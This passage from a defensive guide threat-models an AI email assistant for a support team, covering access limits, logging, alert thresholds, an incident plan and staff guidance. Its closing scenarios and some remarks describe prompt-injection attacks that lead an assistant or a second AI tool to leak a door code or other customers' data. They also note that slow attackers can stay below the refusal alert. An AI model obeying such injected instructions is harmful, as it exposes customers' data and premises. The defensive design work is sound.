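The approved connections are the support mailbox, a read-only view of the customer database, the model provider and the search service. The database view leaves out door codes, so a bug in the application cannot retrieve them. The accounting system and employees' own mailboxes are off limits, and any other AI product needs approval before anyone connects it.

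Permission to manage email drafts can also allow sending, as it does in Gmail, so a thief who stole the assistant's token could send mail even though the developers gave the assistant no sending tool. The IT manager therefore gives the assistant its own account and sets the mail server to refuse outgoing messages from it. Support staff send the finished drafts from their own accounts.

A firewall lets the assistant's server contact only the mail server, the database, the model provider, the search service, the manufacturers' sites and the log store. This blocks a direct connection to a server that an attacker has just rented, but EchoLeak and the Alibaba Cloud episode show that a permitted service can still pass data on or request it.

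For the logs, the IT manager can draw on Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. They argue that operators should expect failures and compromises as part of normal running, and that tests and filters cannot replace monitoring of the whole system. They divide a request into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer, and list what to record for 14 kinds of threat. Tollbridge needs only part of this. For each email, the application records:

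- the full prompt, the source of each part of it, and the model's output
- every tool call, its inputs and result, and whether the code allowed it
- which customer wrote, and which record the assistant read
- the draft, the version that staff sent, who sent it and when

All these entries share a reference number so that someone can later trace a reply back to the email or web page that led to it. The log can show which text was in the prompt when the model followed an instruction, but not why the model followed it.

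The logs can leak too. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They recommend measuring how many sensitive fields the software masks and recording who opens the logs. But masking can remove evidence an investigator needs. As a compromise, Tollbridge keeps the full text for 30 days in an encrypted store that two people can open, and keeps times, tool names, record numbers and decisions for a year. If a leak is discovered after three months, the company can tell when it happened and which records were involved, but can no longer read the hostile email.

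Zhang and colleagues suggest several warning signs, including unusual inputs to tools, actions taken without approval, and sensitive data that gets past a scanner. The numbers in their examples are illustrations, so Tollbridge has to set its own thresholds, and it starts with two alerts.

The first alert looks for another customer's details in a draft. Software compares phone numbers, addresses and customer numbers in the draft with the database, ignoring any that were already in the incoming email. A single match triggers the alert, because the design should make a match impossible. To test it, the IT manager adds a fictitious customer with a unique phone number to the database. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting similar markers, called canary tokens, to detect data crossing from one customer's session to another's.

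The second alert counts tool calls that the code refuses. In a month's trial, the code refused about four calls a day, or 0.4 an hour, mostly because the model tried to look up products missing from the catalogue. If refusals occur at random, a threshold of three in an hour would cause a false alarm about every 13 working days. Tollbridge chooses four, which would cause one about twice a year. Refusals tend to cluster, for instance when a new machine comes out, so false alarms will be somewhat more common than these estimates. An attacker who tries once a day will stay below the threshold and could still succeed after many attempts, so the IT manager also reviews refusals by sender once a week.

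When an alert goes off, Zhang and colleagues want the response to cover triage, tracing the cause and containment. Tollbridge puts containment first because switching off the assistant is cheap: about 20 emails an hour go to six people who know how to answer them. Any of the six may switch it off without asking. The plan for the first hour is:

1. In the first 10 minutes, cancel the assistant's access to the mailbox and database, as well as stopping its server. Tell support staff to answer by hand and to send no waiting drafts.
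2. By minute 25, save copies of the logs, the suspicious email, the drafts and the mail server's record of sent messages. Delete nothing.
3. By minute 45, trace which records the assistant read, what left the company and where it went. Search for the same sender and similar text in earlier emails.
4. By the end of the hour, list the customers who may be affected, write down when the company became aware of the leak, and call whoever handles data protection. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline may already be running.

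If a door code might have leaked, Tollbridge asks the office to change it without waiting for the investigation to finish. The change takes a few minutes and may prove unnecessary, but a burglar could use the old code overnight if the office waited for proof.

### One page for support staff

Support staff cannot inspect the code or read the logs, and they have 30 drafts a day to check, so their threat model has to fit on one page and include only what they can act on. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that a tricked assistant may expose data, misuse tools, take unintended actions, or keep malicious text in a memory that affects later conversations. Tollbridge's assistant keeps no memory from one email to the next, so the page can omit the memory risk.

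| Question | Answer for Tollbridge's support staff |
|---|---|
| What can it see? | The email you are answering and that customer's contact details, contract, invoices and engineers' notes. It cannot see a door code unless someone has typed one into the notes or an email |
| Who can write to it? | Anyone who has our email address, and anyone who can put text on a manufacturer's website. A real customer's email may also quote text from a stranger |
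| What can it send? | Nothing by itself. You send its drafts, so check names, amounts, promises and links first |
| What do I keep out? | Door codes, passwords, card numbers and other customers' details. Keep them out of the notes as well. Do not connect any other AI tool to the mailbox or customer records |
| How do I report something odd? | Leave the draft unsent and do not delete it. Press "Stop and report" or phone the IT manager. Do not forward the email. Nobody will blame you for a false alarm |

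A draft is odd if it mentions another customer, answers a question nobody asked, asks for a password or includes a link that a colleague would not have added. The page does not require staff to find hidden instructions, which may be in white text or on a web page they never see. It prohibits forwarding a suspicious email because another person's assistant might read it, which is how the worm built by Greshake and colleagues spread.

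### Who can do what about each threat

The table below shows who is responsible for addressing each main threat after the redesign. Where more than one party could act, it lists the one with the most effective measure.

| Threat | Who can prevent it | Who can detect it | Who can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email obtains another customer's record | Developer, by limiting lookups | Security team, through the alert for other customers' details | Developer, by sending replies only to the address on file |
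| A search or link carries data out | Developer, by fixing the possible searches and links | Security team, from logs of tool calls and refused connections | Security team, by restricting outgoing traffic |
| A web page puts false advice in a draft | Nobody completely, though the model provider and developer can make it rarer | End user, by reading the draft | End user, by correcting the advice if it has gone out |
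| A thief steals the assistant's mail token | Developer, by storing it safely | Security team, from unfamiliar connections | Security team, by blocking sending and cancelling the token |
| An employee connects another AI product | Security team, by requiring approval | Security team, by checking for new connections | End user, by keeping secrets out of mail and notes |
| Someone types a door code into a customer's notes | End user | End user, if the code appears in a draft | Security team, by having the office change the code |
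| The logs expose customers' mail | Security team, by restricting access | Security team, from the record of who opened them | Security team, by deleting full text after 30 days |
| A flood of email runs up the model bill | Nobody, since anyone can send email | Developer, through a spending alert | Developer, through a daily spending cap |

Analyzing the theft of a door code requires all three threat models. Suppose an intruder has taken over the email account of an office manager, a Tollbridge customer, and wants the code to that office. The intruder can send email from the manager's real address and read the replies.

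If the developers have no threat model, the assistant can still read the door-code field. The intruder asks for the code, the assistant puts it in a draft, and a busy staff member sends it to the address on file.

Suppose instead that the developers have removed the field but the security team has no threat model. An employee connects a second AI product, which summarises the support mailbox and can read the full customer database. It has its own sending tool and none of the developers' limits. In an email, the intruder instructs it to send the code. The developers may not know that the product exists.

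If only the end user's threat model is missing, the assistant can't read the door-code field and nobody can connect a second product. But an employee has typed "4471, side entrance" into the engineers' notes to save a colleague a phone call. The assistant reads those notes because they help it answer questions about repairs. The developers could scan them for four-digit numbers, but the notes are full of part numbers and error codes that look the same. When the intruder asks how to get in, the assistant puts the code in a draft. The alert for other customers' details is not triggered, because the code belongs to the customer whose address is on the email.
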